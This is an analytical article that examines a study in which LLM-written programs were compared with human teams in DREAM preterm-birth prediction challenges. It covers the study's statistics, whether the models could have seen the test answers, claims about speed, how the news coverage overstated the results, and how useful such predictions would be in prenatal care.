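| Task | More accurate | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | Top team | Below 0.001 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Early preterm | Top team | 0.008 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 |
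| Placenta | AI-written program | 0.02 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| Preterm | No clear difference | 0.08 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |

By the third step, two differences already count as real. Only two comparisons could still be false alarms, so the limit is 0.05 divided by two, or 0.025, and the placenta result passes.

Neither correction accounts for choosing the best of six placenta programs, which is a more serious problem. Two of the programs made identical predictions, so there were at most five separate chances to beat the winning team. Multiplying the p-value by five gives 0.10, which is no longer significant. This adjustment is probably too strict, because programs trained on the same placentas tend to make similar errors. The winning team had also come first partly by luck, which made it harder to beat. There is good evidence that the best program was about as accurate as the winning team's model,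 but weaker evidence that it was more accurate.

The competition ranked teams by RMSE, but the t-test compared absolute errors, and the two measures can rank models differently. Suppose one model is wrong by 1 week on each of four placentas, and another is right on three but wrong by 2.4 weeks on the fourth. The second model has a lower average absolute error (0.6 weeks against 1) but a higher RMSE (1.2 weeks against 1).

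The best program had a lower RMSE than the winners, and the t-test also favoured it, so the two measures probably agree. But the t-test's p-value of 0.02 does not apply to the 0.12-week difference in RMSE. If the program's average error was about 0.9 weeks, as its RMSE suggests, that was about 0.1 weeks lower than the winners' average error. The p-value then implies a 95% interval for this difference of roughly 0.02 to 0.18 weeks, or 3 to 30 hours. The researchers could have tested the difference in RMSE directly by resampling the placentas and recalculating both models' RMSEs each time. They already used resampling to get a confidence interval for each RMSE.

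### "Matches or exceeds" the median team

In their abstract, Sarwal and colleagues say that the top AI-written models match or exceed the median team on all four tasks. The differences, with a plus sign where the AI-written program did better, are:

| Task | Difference from the median team |
|---|---|
| Placenta | +1.38 weeks |
| Early preterm | +0.01 AUROC |
| Preterm | −0.01 AUROC |
| Blood | −0.02 weeks |

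The AI had one clear win, one score slightly above the median and two slightly below. "Matches" is reasonable if it means "about the same as." The blood median is rounded to 5.4, so the AI's score on that task could be slightly better or worse than the exact median. In their preprint, Sarwal and colleagues made the stronger claim that the top LLM matched or exceeded the top-performing teams, which was true only of the placenta task.

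The researchers did not report significance tests against the median team, but the placenta difference is so large that a test is hardly necessary. If the errors follow a bell curve, the standard error of an RMSE with 384 test placentas is roughly the RMSE divided by √768, or 0.09 weeks for the median team and 0.04 for the program. The gap between them is about 14 times the combined standard error, so it would remain significant after any reasonable correction for multiple tests. It is also more than 11 times the program's lead over the winning team.

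But the median placenta team was a weak benchmark. Its RMSE was 2.5 weeks, while the 2019 clock's published accuracy corresponds to roughly 1.4 weeks, though on different placentas. DREAM Challenges described that clock on the competition's website, so many teams may have done worse than a formula they could have looked up, perhaps because their models had fit patterns specific to the public studies.

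The near-ties on the other tasks are harder to interpret, because similar scores don't prove that two models are equally good. Using the same guess about chance variation as before, the true difference between the best program and the median team on the preterm task could easily be 0.08 in either direction. To establish equivalence, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how small a difference counts as negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference fell within that limit.

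Entering LLM users in an ordinary competition avoids some of these problems. In *Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges*, graduate students used LLMs to work on biomedical problems on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. Their scores were often close to those of the leading human participants but did not top the leaderboards. But the students could contribute their own judgement, so their scores measure a person and an LLM working together.

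### Whether the LLMs had already seen the answers

LLMs learn from large amounts of public text, which might have included these competitions' data, papers and code. If an LLM had memorised the test answers and used them, its score would be invalid. Remembering a good method would not invalidate the score, since human experts also rely on what they have read.

The LLMs in the study came out between May 2024 and January 2025. By then, the material from two of the three competitions was public:

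| Competition | Test data public | Winning method public |
|---|---|---|
| Blood | By 2021 | June 2021 |
| Vaginal bacteria | December 2023 | December 2023 |
| Placenta | July 2025 | By January 2025 |

For the blood task, *Crowdsourcing assessment of maternal blood multi-omics for predicting gestational age* described the winning ridge regression and reported that the organisers had shared the data. An OmicsDI entry from May 2021 describes a column that marks each sample as training or test, but the entry covers older public data, which the organisers had kept out of the test set. For the bacterial tasks, Golob and colleagues released the outcomes of the women in the test set and the code for the teams' models.

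The answers for the placenta test data were published too late for any of the LLMs to have been trained on them. The data's GEO entry is dated 10 July 2025, three days after the date in the preprint's identifier. The researchers could use the data earlier because some of them had organised the competition.

Memorised answers would have been difficult to use even on the other tasks, because an LLM would have had to write them into its program. For the blood task, that would mean a list of up to 368 gestational ages, which anyone reading the program would notice.

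An LLM could more easily have memorized which method won, but if so, it did not help much. The three blood programs had errors almost a week larger than those of the winning ridge regression, whose description had been public for years. The original winning method for the early preterm task was also easy to copy, but the best AI-written program scored far below it, though it had less data. The LLMs beat the winning team only on the task with the newest solution, whereas one would expect copying to help more with older solutions.

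The two successful placenta programs did not copy the winners' multi-stage model either. The manual for the winners' software, *Placental Epigenetic Clock to Estimate Aging by DNA Methylation*, is dated 27 January 2025, around the time DeepSeek-R1 came out, so it was probably too late to be in either LLM's training data.

The LLMs could well have picked up the general approach from older work, though. *Prenatal Exposure to Metals Is Associated with Placental Decelerated Epigenetic Gestational Age* reports that Lee and colleagues built their 2019 placental clock with elastic-net regression, a close relative of ridge regression. The human teams in 2024 could read the same papers, and the runners-up used elastic net, so prior knowledge gave the LLMs no obvious unfair advantage on the placenta task. It did give them one on the blood task, because the human teams competed in 2019, two years before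 the winning method was published.

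## The claim of speed, and how the study was reported

Gadye's UCSF article compares the six months that the AI project took with the nearly two years it took to compile and publish the results of the bacterial competition. But the first period ends when the researchers submitted their paper, and the second when a journal published the organisers' paper. The gap is much smaller when measured between the same stages of each project. The LLMs saved a lot of time on writing code, but that was only a small part of either project.

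### Writing and running the code

Sarwal and colleagues report that the successful LLMs typically wrote a program in a few seconds to two minutes. Gadye estimates that an experienced programmer would need a few hours to a few days. If that means three hours to three eight-hour days, an LLM that takes two minutes is 90 to 720 times faster. These are estimates, since the researchers didn't time a programmer on the same tasks, but the LLMs' advantage is so large that the exact figure hardly matters.

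The two minutes don't include writing the request, checking the program or dealing with a crash. About two-thirds of the study's attempts failed, and the researchers recorded these failures without trying to fix them. The study therefore doesn't show how long a user would need to get a working program. It might take a few minutes with o3-mini-high and R, but none of the LLMs produced a working Python program for the blood task.

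A program's running time doesn't depend on who wrote it. The AI-written placenta programs probably ran faster than the leading teams' models because ridge regression needs less computing, so a human programmer who chose it would have saved the same amount of time. If a program takes two minutes to write and three hours to run, writing it accounts for about 1% of the total time.

### The competition window

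Sarwal and colleagues also compare the LLMs' writing time with the three months that teams had to submit their entries. The window for the bacterial competition was a little shorter, at 73 days. Golob and colleagues report that it opened on 5 July 2022 and closed on 16 September.

The time allowed before a deadline is a poor measure of how long a team worked, because a team could join late or spend most of the summer on other things. The Techtmann lab's original winning entry for the early preterm task was a random forest with default settings, which an experienced programmer could probably write in an afternoon once the data were in order.

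### Six months against nearly two years

The table shows how long each project took from its start to publication in a journal:

| Project | Start | Paper published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood competition | 4 May 2019 | 15 June 2021 | 25 |
| Bacterial competition | 5 July 2022 | 21 December 2023 | 18 |
| Placenta competition | About 3 June 2024 | 15 August 2025 | 14 |
| AI study | About January 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 13 |

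Wayne State University's *WSU/PRB researchers lead preterm birth prediction challenge* (2019) gives the launch date of the blood competition, and a later announcement by the university gives the publication date. The start date used for the placenta competition is the date of its entry on the DREAM Challenges website, which is probably close to the launch. A conference programme from the International Society for Computational Biology lists a session on that competition for 1 October 2024, so teams probably had less than four months. Bhatti and colleagues published their paper on the competition in August 2025.

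The AI study's start date is an estimate. Sarwal and colleagues posted their preprint, a version made public before peer review, in July 2025. If they submitted the paper to the journal at about the same time, the project began six months earlier, in January. Four of the eight LLMs they chose came out that month, which fits this estimate.

By this measure, the AI study took about as long as the placenta competition and five months less than the bacterial one. The bacterial competition's paper appeared 15 months after entries closed, so "nearly two years" is too long for the period Gadye describes. The figure may include preparation before the launch, or it may refer to the blood competition, which took just over two years from launch to publication.

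Comparing the projects at the preprint stage leaves out the time journals took. The bacterial competition's organisers posted their preprint in March 2023, eight months after the launch and about six months after entries closed. The AI project took six months from the first idea to submission. The organisers therefore took about as long to evaluate the entries and write up the results as the AI team took for its whole project. They also had more to evaluate, with at least 246 submissions by the lower of their two published counts, compared with the AI team's 48 original programs.

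Live Science reports that the AI project took about three months to produce results and another three to produce the manuscript. The four successful LLMs wrote 24 of the original programs, which would have taken only 48 minutes at two minutes each. Most of the six months went on designing the experiment, running and scoring the programs, and writing the paper. Someone who only wanted a working prediction model from the same data could have had one in a day, so the LLMs did their part of the work faster than the six-month total suggests.

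Sirota told Live Science that "we got lucky with the review process here." The journal published the paper about seven months after its preprint, compared with about nine months for the paper on the bacterial competition.

### How much faster code speeds up a project

In Gadye's article, Sirota says that generative AI could ease "one of the biggest bottlenecks in data science," the work of building analysis pipelines. A pipeline is the chain of programs that turns data into a result. How much a project gains from building one faster depends on how much of its time that step takes. Computer scientists calculate this with Amdahl's law:

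overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original total time taken by one step, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. The bacterial competition took 534 days from launch to publication, and teams had 73 of those days to build their models, so f is 0.137. Even if LLMs had cut the 73 days to nothing, the whole process would have been only 1.16 times faster, with the paper coming out after 15 months instead of 18.

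The gain is larger for a researcher who spends most of the day programming. If coding takes half of a project and becomes 100 times faster, the whole project becomes 1.98 times faster. Sirota's claim is therefore plausible for some kinds of work, but a competition is a poor example because organisers spend so much time on tasks other than coding.

### The data were already there

The AI project also started with data that other people had spent years collecting and preparing. For the bacterial tasks, the organisers had merged nine studies and obtained data from two new groups of women for the test set. A UCSF laboratory extracted and sequenced the DNA in 172 of the test samples. The test data became available only after the teams had received the training data, so the organisers had to fit the test data into the existing tables.

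UCSF's *Predicting Early Deliveries* credits more than 50 authors with defining the task, providing the data and evaluating the models. The paper on the bacterial competition lists 52 authors, including members of the leading teams. The AI paper lists 12, including five of those 52. Oskotsky, who helped lead both projects, says in Gadye's article, "This kind of work is only possible with open data sharing."

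The organisers merged the nine studies before the competition launched, so the 18 months in the table don't include that work. Including it would make the competition look slower, but the AI study depended on the same work, so a fair comparison would include it for both projects or neither.

A new research question may need new samples, and LLMs can't shorten the wait for pregnancy outcomes. If a woman gives a sample at 12 weeks and delivers at 40, researchers must wait 28 weeks to learn the outcome. That is more than six months, which is longer than the whole AI project took.

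### What the students did

The most striking claim in the coverage is that beginners did the work. Gadye writes that Reuben Sarwal, a master's student, and Victor Tarca, a high school student, made viable prediction models with AI assistance, and that the AI tools "didn't require a village of experts." The list of contributions in the paper gives a fuller picture:

| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Conceiving the study | Sirota, Oskotsky, Adi Tarca |
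| Designing the methods | Adi Tarca, Bhatti, Stolovitzky, Sirota, Oskotsky |
| Carrying out the investigation | Sarwal, Victor Tarca, Claire Dubin |
| Supervising | Sirota, Bhattacharya, Butte, Adi Tarca, Oskotsky |

The two students carried out the experiment with one other researcher and helped write the first draft of the paper. But experts had chosen the questions and designed the methods, and five people supervised the work. Two authors reviewed what happened when the programs ran, and between them they had experience contributing R packages that other scientists use.

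Checking the programs probably required more expertise than producing them. A crash is obvious, but finding data leakage means reading the code closely, and a beginner working alone might not know to look for it.

Adi Tarca says in Gadye's article that generative AI will sometimes spare researchers who know little data science from having to "form wide collaborations or spend hours debugging code." He may well be right, but the study doesn't test either part of that prediction. It was a collaboration between people at several institutions, and its rules didn't allow debugging. It also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how the students would have done without LLMs, or whether experts would have got better results with the same LLMs.

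A direct test would assign beginners at random to work with or without an LLM. They would receive a medical question and the data, but no expert help with the request. Independent experts would then judge whether each analysis was correct, without knowing who had used an LLM.

### How the claims changed in the news

Several outlets retold Gadye's article with stronger headlines. SciTechDaily titled its version, which carries the university's byline, *AI Chatbots Just Outperformed Human Teams in Analyzing Medical Data* (2026), and Digital Journal titled its version *Generative AI beats human research teams for analysing pregnancy data*. TUN's *AI Chatbots Help Predict Preterm Birth From Big Data in Minutes* focuses on speed. AcademicJobs' *Generative AI Outperforms Human Teams in Analyzing Complex Medical Datasets* and *AI Chatbots Matched Expert Data Teams on Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026)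 are less careful.

| Claim | Source | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI tools did as well as the human teams | Gadye | They roughly matched the median team on the tasks they completed, but Gemini completed only the bacterial ones |
| AI sometimes beat people at predicting preterm birth | SciTechDaily | AI's only win was at estimating gestational age from placentas |
| No human edited the code | TUN | The researchers made small edits but did not fix mistakes |
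| Four tools matched the top human teams | AcademicJobs | Sarwal and colleagues credit two LLMs with beating a top team, on one task |
| AI did worst on the placenta task | *AI Chatbots Matched Expert Data Teams on Preterm Birth Prediction* | It did best on that task |
| The code predicted gestational age at birth | Live Science | On the blood task, it estimated gestational age when the blood was drawn |

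Some of these errors came from the university. Gadye's headline says that AI bots "accurately" analysed data to predict preterm birth, although the bots' best scores on the two preterm tasks were close to guessing. Gadye also writes that most groups in the bacterial competition achieved its goal of finding patterns that could indicate preterm birth. That is generous, since the median team's AUROC was 0.58.

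Outlets introduced other errors when they rewrote the story. The human teams had finished months or years before the LLMs received their prompts, and nobody assigned people to work with or without AI. Gadye describes teams of scientists and a team working with AI that received the same task. SciTechDaily says the researchers "created a direct comparison" between teams with and without AI, and Digital Journal says they assigned identical tasks to different groups. A reader would naturally picture one experiment with both kinds of team working at the same time.

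AcademicJobs also gives "Write code to predict preterm birth from this microbiome data" as an example of the researchers' "simple prompts." The real prompts were much more detailed. This matters to anyone hoping to repeat the result, because an LLM given only that sentence would have to guess much of what the researchers specified.

Live Science also misused the word "accuracy", defining it as the share of predictions that are correct, but the study reported AUROC and errors in weeks. UCSF made a similar mistake in its earlier article about the bacterial competition, reporting the winning AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.69 as "87% accuracy" and 69%. An AUROC of 0.87 does not mean that a model classifies 87% of women correctly.

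Gadye's article does warn scientists to watch for misleading results and step in when AI fails, and it calls the technology "no replacement for human expertise." SciTechDaily, Digital Journal and TUN kept versions of these warnings, but well below their headlines.

Sarwal and colleagues toned down their comparison with the human teams between the preprint and the journal article, which was an improvement. But they also dropped a condition from the abstract. In the preprint, they limited the promise of more research output to analyses of "standardized datasets from public repositories." That condition was worth keeping, because the study used only data that others had already organised.

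### Reactions from other scientists

Independent comment on the study is scarce. Live Science interviewed three scientists from outside the team, but the remarks it published are about AI in research or medicine generally and do not assess the study's methods or results.

Ian McCulloh, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that people expect too much of AI and overlook human mistakes. He describes a client who complained that an AI system missed 15% of cases, without realising that his own employees missed 25%. The study likewise compares LLMs with people instead of with perfection. But the best human teams did far better on the early preterm task, so McCulloh's argument is no reason to prefer the AI-written programs there.

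Ethan Goh, a physician and researcher at Stanford University, pointed out that health care has no standard benchmarks for AI, and that new models soon become too capable for the few tests that exist. Old DREAM challenges could help because they come with human scores, but they become less useful as tests once their answers are public. The third scientist, Zifeng Wang, described his own research on having people review an AI system's plan before the system writes code.

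Sarwal and colleagues' preprint seems to have attracted little public discussion either. Its page on Sciety, a website that gathers reviews of preprints, shows no reviews or comments.

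## What the predictions would be worth in prenatal care

None of the AI-written programs is accurate enough to guide a pregnant woman's care. The best program for predicting preterm birth would find about 17 of every 110 preterm births and raise 89 false alarms. The blood estimate of gestational age is several times less accurate than an ordinary scan, and the placental estimate usually needs tissue that doctors can't get until after the birth.

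### What an AUROC means for 1,000 women

An AUROC doesn't directly show how many women a test would find. To work that out, take 1,000 pregnant women, of whom 110 will deliver preterm (the 11% rate that Sarwal and colleagues use). Assume that risk scores follow a bell curve among the women who will deliver at term, and a second curve of the same width, shifted upwards, among those who will deliver preterm. Then

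AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here d is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The √2 appears because an AUROC compares two randomly chosen women, and the difference between two scores varies more than a single score does.

Suppose doctors accept a 10% false-alarm rate. For the best AI-written program, with an AUROC of 0.57, the steps are:

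1. 57% of a bell curve lies below 0.176, so d ÷ √2 is 0.176 and d is 0.25.
2. The top 10% of a bell curve starts 1.28 standard deviations above its average. A cut-off there flags 89 of the 890 women who will deliver at term.
3. The preterm group's average is 0.25 higher, so the same cut-off is only 1.03 standard deviations above it. About 15.1% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.
4. 15.1% of 110 is about 17 women.

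For the winning team's AUROC of 0.68, d is 0.66, and the cut-off is 0.62 standard deviations above the preterm group's average. That finds 26.8% of the preterm births, or about 29. The number of false alarms is 89 in every row below:

| Model | AUROC | Preterm births found | Missed | Risk for a flagged woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 11 | 99 | 11% |
| Best AI-written program | 0.57 | 17 | 93 | 16% |
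| Median team | 0.58 | 18 | 92 | 16% |
| Top team | 0.68 | 29 | 81 | 25% |

The AI-written program finds six more preterm births than picking women at random would, but its confidence interval is wide enough that even those six could be due to chance. A negative result offers very little reassurance, since a woman the program doesn't flag still has a 10.4% risk of preterm birth, compared with 11% before the test.

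Early preterm births are rarer, so false alarms weigh more heavily. About 17 of the 1,000 women would deliver before 32 weeks. With the same false-alarm rate, the best AI-written program would find three of them and the winning team's model, with its AUROC of 0.92, would find 13. That is a very good result, but the model would also flag 98 other women, more than seven for each early preterm birth it found. (Some of those 98 would still deliver before 37 weeks.)

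The competition's test set would make any of these models look more useful than it is, because 60 of its 148 women, or about 40%, delivered preterm. In 1,000 women with that mix, the AI-written program would find 61 preterm births and raise 60 false alarms, so about half of its warnings would be right. In the ordinary group, only 16% would be. The program and its cut-off are the same in both groups, but the test set has more preterm births to find and fewer term births to flag by mistake.

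The AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it compares preterm with term cases however many there are of each. But it depends on which women researchers recruit. The Wayne State term group had no complications, which probably made the preterm cases easier to pick out.

### Estimating the stage of pregnancy

The best blood program had an RMSE of 5.42 weeks. If its errors follow a bell curve, about a third of women would get an estimate off by more than that, and one in 20 would get one off by more than 10.6 weeks. For a woman 20 weeks pregnant, the program could plausibly give any answer from 9 to 31 weeks, which is too wide a range for a doctor to use in deciding whether a labour is early.

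A first-trimester scan usually estimates gestational age to within a week. Even without a trained operator, ultrasound is far more accurate than the blood program. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* describes a "blind sweep", in which a health worker moves the probe across the abdomen in a fixed pattern. An AI system reads the images, so the worker doesn't have to. GadgetBond's *Google AI ultrasound matches expert sonographer accuracy in study* (2026) reports average errors of 4.18 and 4.48 days from a study in Chicago and Nairobi. The blood program's average error, estimated from its RMSE, is about 30 days, roughly seven times as large.

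Sarwal and colleagues also fault ultrasound dating because only 55.1% of women deliver within a week of their due date. This is weak evidence that the dating is inaccurate, because healthy pregnancies differ in length. Even if doctors knew the exact day of conception, many women would deliver more than a week before or after their due date.

A blood test for gestational age may not be much help where women can't get an ultrasound scan, because measuring the activity of thousands of genes takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is likely to be even harder to reach than a portable scanner. Devex's *Could AI ultrasounds be the 'great equalizer' for maternal health?* reports that in many low-income countries about half of pregnant women never have a scan. The blood test would also have to compete with handheld AI devices. UNC's *AI-enabled device revolutionizes pregnancy care* (2024) describes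 a study in which novices using one dated pregnancies as accurately as expert sonographers.

The placenta program is much more accurate, but the tissue it needs is usually available too late to help date the pregnancy. Doctors can take a small sample of placental tissue during pregnancy to look for genetic disorders, but this carries a small risk of miscarriage, which is too great to justify sampling just to date the pregnancy.

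The program's value is therefore in research on placental ageing. The number of placentas needed to detect a given difference in ageing between two groups grows with the square of the clock's error. Reducing the error from the winning team's 1.24 weeks to 1.12 would cut that number by about 18%, if none of the error reflects real differences in ageing. This would help because samples are scarce in this field.

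### Other ways of predicting preterm birth

Researchers who use other kinds of data often report AUROCs well above 0.57, but most of those studies have serious weaknesses.

The largest body of work uses routine clinical data such as age, weight, blood pressure and medical history. Zhang, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes*, reviewed 90 studies, 68 of which covered preterm birth. The median AUROC for preterm birth was 0.73 (range 0.50 to 0.93). The reviewers judged every study's evaluation to be at high risk of bias and found no improvement in quality since 2022. Some models used information unavailable at the time of prediction, such as birth weight. Larger studies tended to report lower AUROCs, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished.

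In studies that tried both machine learning and logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, the best machine-learning model typically had an AUROC only 0.01 higher. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models based on routine data may have reached their limit. If so, an LLM that writes better code for the same data wouldn't help much either.

Another study, which MIT announced in December 2026, came to a similarly cautious conclusion. McCormick (2026), in *Could AI be used to predict pregnancy complications?*, describes how researchers at MIT and Kaiser Permanente Northern California trained models on more than 400,000 pregnancies to predict seven outcomes, including preterm birth, from measurements that clinics already collect. They then tested the models on a smaller national dataset, All of Us. They also reviewed over 800 earlier papers and found that many models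 needed specialised data or worked poorly on patients unlike those they were trained on. Cassandra Parent, the first author, named gestational diabetes, pre-eclampsia and gestational hypertension, but not preterm birth, as conditions where predictions could have clinical impact at a reasonable cost.

#### Ultrasound

The best-established measurement is the length of the cervix, which tends to shorten before labour. *Prognostic value of cervical length for spontaneous preterm birth in asymptomatic women* (2026) pools data on 91,404 women from 27 studies. At about 20 weeks, the average length was 40 mm. Women with a 30 mm cervix had 2.1 times the odds of a spontaneous preterm birth compared with women at 40 mm, and women with a 20 mm cervix had 6.2 times the odds. If the risk at 40 mm were 4%, for example, it would be about 8% at 30 mm and 21% at 20 mm.

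A short cervix is a strong warning sign, but few women have one, and most preterm births happen to women who don't. If cervical length follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9 mm, about 5% of women would have a cervix shorter than 25 mm, the usual definition of short.

AI might get more from ultrasound images than a single length measurement. The *Perinatal artificial intelligence in ultrasound (PAIR) study* tested a system that predicts the time of delivery from the images alone. The system's first version detected 39% of preterm births with a 7% false-alarm rate, and had an AUROC of 0.757. Among the 1,000 women, it would detect about 43 of the 110 preterm births and raise 62 false alarms. This is much better than any of the bacterial models did on the preterm task.

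The latest version explained 92% of the variation in days until delivery, the study's most impressive figure, but most of that variation comes from when the scan took place. A woman at 12 weeks has about 28 weeks to go and a woman at 30 weeks has about ten, so a program that estimated only the stage of pregnancy would also score well. For spontaneous preterm births, the PAIR study gives an average error of 20 days. Assuming that every pregnancy lasts 39 weeks would give an error of 28 days for a birth at 35 weeks, so the system does better, but not by a lot.

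Danish researchers have trained another system on images of the cervix. *The combined use of cervical ultrasound and deep learning* (2026) compares it with cervical length in women scanned between 2008 and 2018.

#### Blood

The blood test that attracted most attention in 2026 measures three proteins linked to the placenta. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Early gestational prediction of spontaneous preterm birth*, began with 1,126 genes whose activity in the placenta differed between preterm and term births. They narrowed these down to 21 proteins that they could measure reliably in blood, and kept the three that were consistently higher in women who later delivered preterm. They then tested the combination in four groups:

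| Group | Women | Delivered preterm | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 25 | 14 | 0.74 (0.59 to 0.88) |
| Stanford | 50 | 31 | 0.93 (0.88 to 0.99) |
| Hangzhou | 308 | 114 | 0.80 (0.75 to 0.85) |
| Shenzhen | 73 | 23 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.95) |

The Chinese results are the most convincing because the researchers chose the proteins using the two American groups. In the Stanford group, all 19 women who delivered at term were white, and their median body mass index was 22.5. Among the 31 who delivered preterm, 13 were white, and the median body mass index for all 31 was 28.2. A protein that rises with body weight could therefore distinguish the term from the preterm deliveries even if it had no connection to preterm birth.

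The evidence for very early testing is weaker than Luo and colleagues' abstract suggests. The abstract gives AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.97 for the first two trimesters, but a table in the paper lists first-trimester AUROCs of 0.71 in Hangzhou and 0.77 in Shenzhen. The interval for Hangzhou runs from 0.42 to 0.99, which includes 0.5, the AUROC expected from guessing. March of Dimes' *PRC Doctors Create Preterm Birth Blood Test* (2026) reports that the test could detect risk as early as five weeks, but adds that the sample at that stage was small and that the finding needs further validation.

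Luo and colleagues also compared their test with the two-protein ratio behind PreTRM, a commercial test. The ratio's AUROC was only 0.59 in Hangzhou and 0.61 in Shenzhen. But PreTRM is designed for blood taken at 18 to 20 weeks, and many of these samples were taken earlier or later, which may have lowered the ratio's AUROC.

Another approach uses fragments of DNA and RNA that circulate in the mother's blood. LabMedica's *Multi-Omics AI Model Improves Preterm Birth Prediction Accuracy* (2025) describes GeneLLM, a language model from the Chinese company BGI Genomics. GeneLLM makes the prediction itself, whereas the LLMs in the UCSF and Wayne State study only wrote code. In a study of 682 women, it had an AUROC of 0.89 using DNA and RNA together. Zhou Si, the study's first author, called the model "ready for clinical translation", which seems premature for a result from one case-control study.

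Both blood studies used a nested case-control design. The researchers followed a large group of pregnant women, then analyzed blood from those who delivered preterm and from a selection of those who didn't. This design saves a lot of laboratory work and still uses samples taken before the outcome. It also inflates the share of preterm births, which was 40% across the four groups in the protein study, the same as in the bacterial test set. Luo and colleagues recalculated their results for realistic preterm birth rates of 10.4% in the United States and 5.9% in China, which many studies don't do.

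Under the same assumptions as before, with 89 false alarms per 1,000 women, the reported AUROCs would translate into these numbers:

| Data | AUROC | Preterm births found, of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaginal bacteria, best AI-written program | 0.57 | 17 |
| Routine clinical data, median of published studies | 0.73 | 37 |
| Three blood proteins, Hangzhou | 0.80 | 51 |
| Blood DNA and RNA | 0.89 | 74 |

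The figures for the blood tests would probably be lower in ordinary care. The protein study, for instance, excluded women whose doctors delivered them early for medical reasons, but the 110 include these births. Even after a large drop, the blood tests would still be well ahead of the bacterial programs, so better measurements seem to offer more improvement than better code.

### What a usable test needs

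Researchers need to validate a test on new patients in ordinary care by fixing the model and its cut-off in advance, testing every eligible woman, and waiting for the births. Few have done this. In the review by Zhang and colleagues, 81 of the 90 studies used existing records, and only 11 tested a model on outside data. In seven of those 11, the outside data was just data from a later period.

Rigshospitalet's *The Impact of Image Acquisition in Cervical Ultrasound on AI-Based Prediction* describes a better design. This Danish study, which began in March 2026, has a target of 2,000 women, enrolled at their routine second-trimester scan, and will test whether an existing AI model works equally well with different image settings. If about 5% of the women have a spontaneous preterm birth, the roughly 100 cases will be enough to measure an AUROC of about 0.75 to within ±0.06, compared with about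 ±0.09 for the bacterial competition's test set.

The predicted risks must also be accurate, which statisticians call calibration. A third of the women in the bacterial training set delivered preterm, so a model fitted to them will predict risks that are far too high for most patients. The odds of preterm birth were about 1 to 2 in the training set, or 0.5, but are 11 to 89 among the 1,000 women, or 0.124. Correcting for this means multiplying the predicted odds by about a quarter, so a predicted risk of 50%, which is odds of 1, should become odds of about 0.25, or a risk of 20%. Ruhle and colleagues note that their own model of Mexican women would need this kind of adjustment before use. An AUROC doesn't reveal the problem, because correcting the risks leaves the women's ranking unchanged.

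A model also has to perform well in different populations. Golob and colleagues note that an earlier model based on vaginal bacteria had AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.79 across datasets. At 0.28, the model usually ranked term births as riskier than preterm ones. Clinical models have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Smart Pregnancy*, a 2025 review, lists an American model whose AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.63 when researchers validated it. Among the 1,000 women, that drop would mean finding 23 preterm births instead of 32.

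The hardest requirement is a treatment that helps the women the test flags. Sarwal and colleagues name only one effective preventive treatment, vaginal progesterone for women with a short cervix. Luo and colleagues add cervical cerclage, a stitch that holds the cervix closed, and low-dose aspirin. Doctors also use cerclage when the cervix is short, and aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia if high-risk women start it before 16 weeks.

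These treatments work for particular problems. Progesterone has not been shown to work in women with worrying vaginal bacteria and a long cervix, so a doctor wouldn't know how to treat such a patient from a high score alone. The doctor could measure her cervix, but many clinics could offer that scan to everyone and skip the bacterial test. *AI-assisted point of care ultrasound and an innovative vaginal speculum* cites evidence that universal cervical screening before 24 weeks is associated with fewer preterm births among women with no previous preterm birth.

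Some researchers have therefore focused on risks that can be treated. NYU (2025) announced a risk index built on factors that doctors already know how to treat, for example with low-dose aspirin. *Screening, Treating STIs During Pregnancy May Cut Preterm Birth Risk* (Solomon and Sohrabi, 2026) reports that testing for three common sexually transmitted infections twice during pregnancy, and treating them, may lower the risk of preterm birth.

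How accurate a test must be depends on the treatment that follows it. Suppose a treatment prevented a third of preterm births in the women who took it, whatever the cause (an invented and optimistic figure). With the best AI-written program, doctors would treat 106 women and prevent five or six preterm births, or one for every 19 women treated. With the winning team's model, they would prevent one for every 12, and by treating women at random, one for every 27. If the treatment were cheap and safe, one for every 19 might be acceptable, but then there would be a good case for offering it to everyone. If it were risky or expensive, the program would be too inaccurate to justify giving it.

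Predicting a preterm birth can help even if doctors can't prevent it. A woman at high risk can plan to deliver in a hospital with neonatal intensive care, and doctors can give her steroids to help the baby's lungs mature. But steroids work best when given within about a week before delivery, so doctors need to know when the birth will happen, and none of the four tasks was to predict that. Establishing whether babies do better would require a randomised trial comparing women who get a test and the care that follows it with women who get usual care.

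## AI-written analysis in biomedical research since the study

Sarwal and colleagues named AI agents as the next thing to test. An agent is an LLM that can run its own code, read the result and try again. Researchers have since built many agents, and the best perform far better than the programs that LLMs wrote in a single attempt for the study. Agents now beat most human entries on public leaderboards when given a tidy dataset and a clear outcome to predict, but even the best reproduce only about half of a published study's results when given all its raw data.

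### How an agent works

Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentomics*, describe a typical system. The user supplies a table of data, and the agent works through it in rounds:

1. Explore the data.
2. Split them into a training set and a validation set.
3. Decide how to represent the measurements and what type of prediction model to fit.
4. Write a training program and run it. If it crashes, read the error message, fix the code and run it again.
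5. Write a second program that applies the model to new data, and fix that in the same way.
6. Look for patterns in the model's mistakes.

Ordinary software, not the LLM, checks the programs and calculates the scores. Before each new round, the LLM reads a summary of all earlier rounds and plans another attempt. When time runs out, the system keeps the model with the best validation score and tests it on data withheld from the agent. A round takes about half an hour and costs about 45 cents, and an eight-hour run costs about $9.

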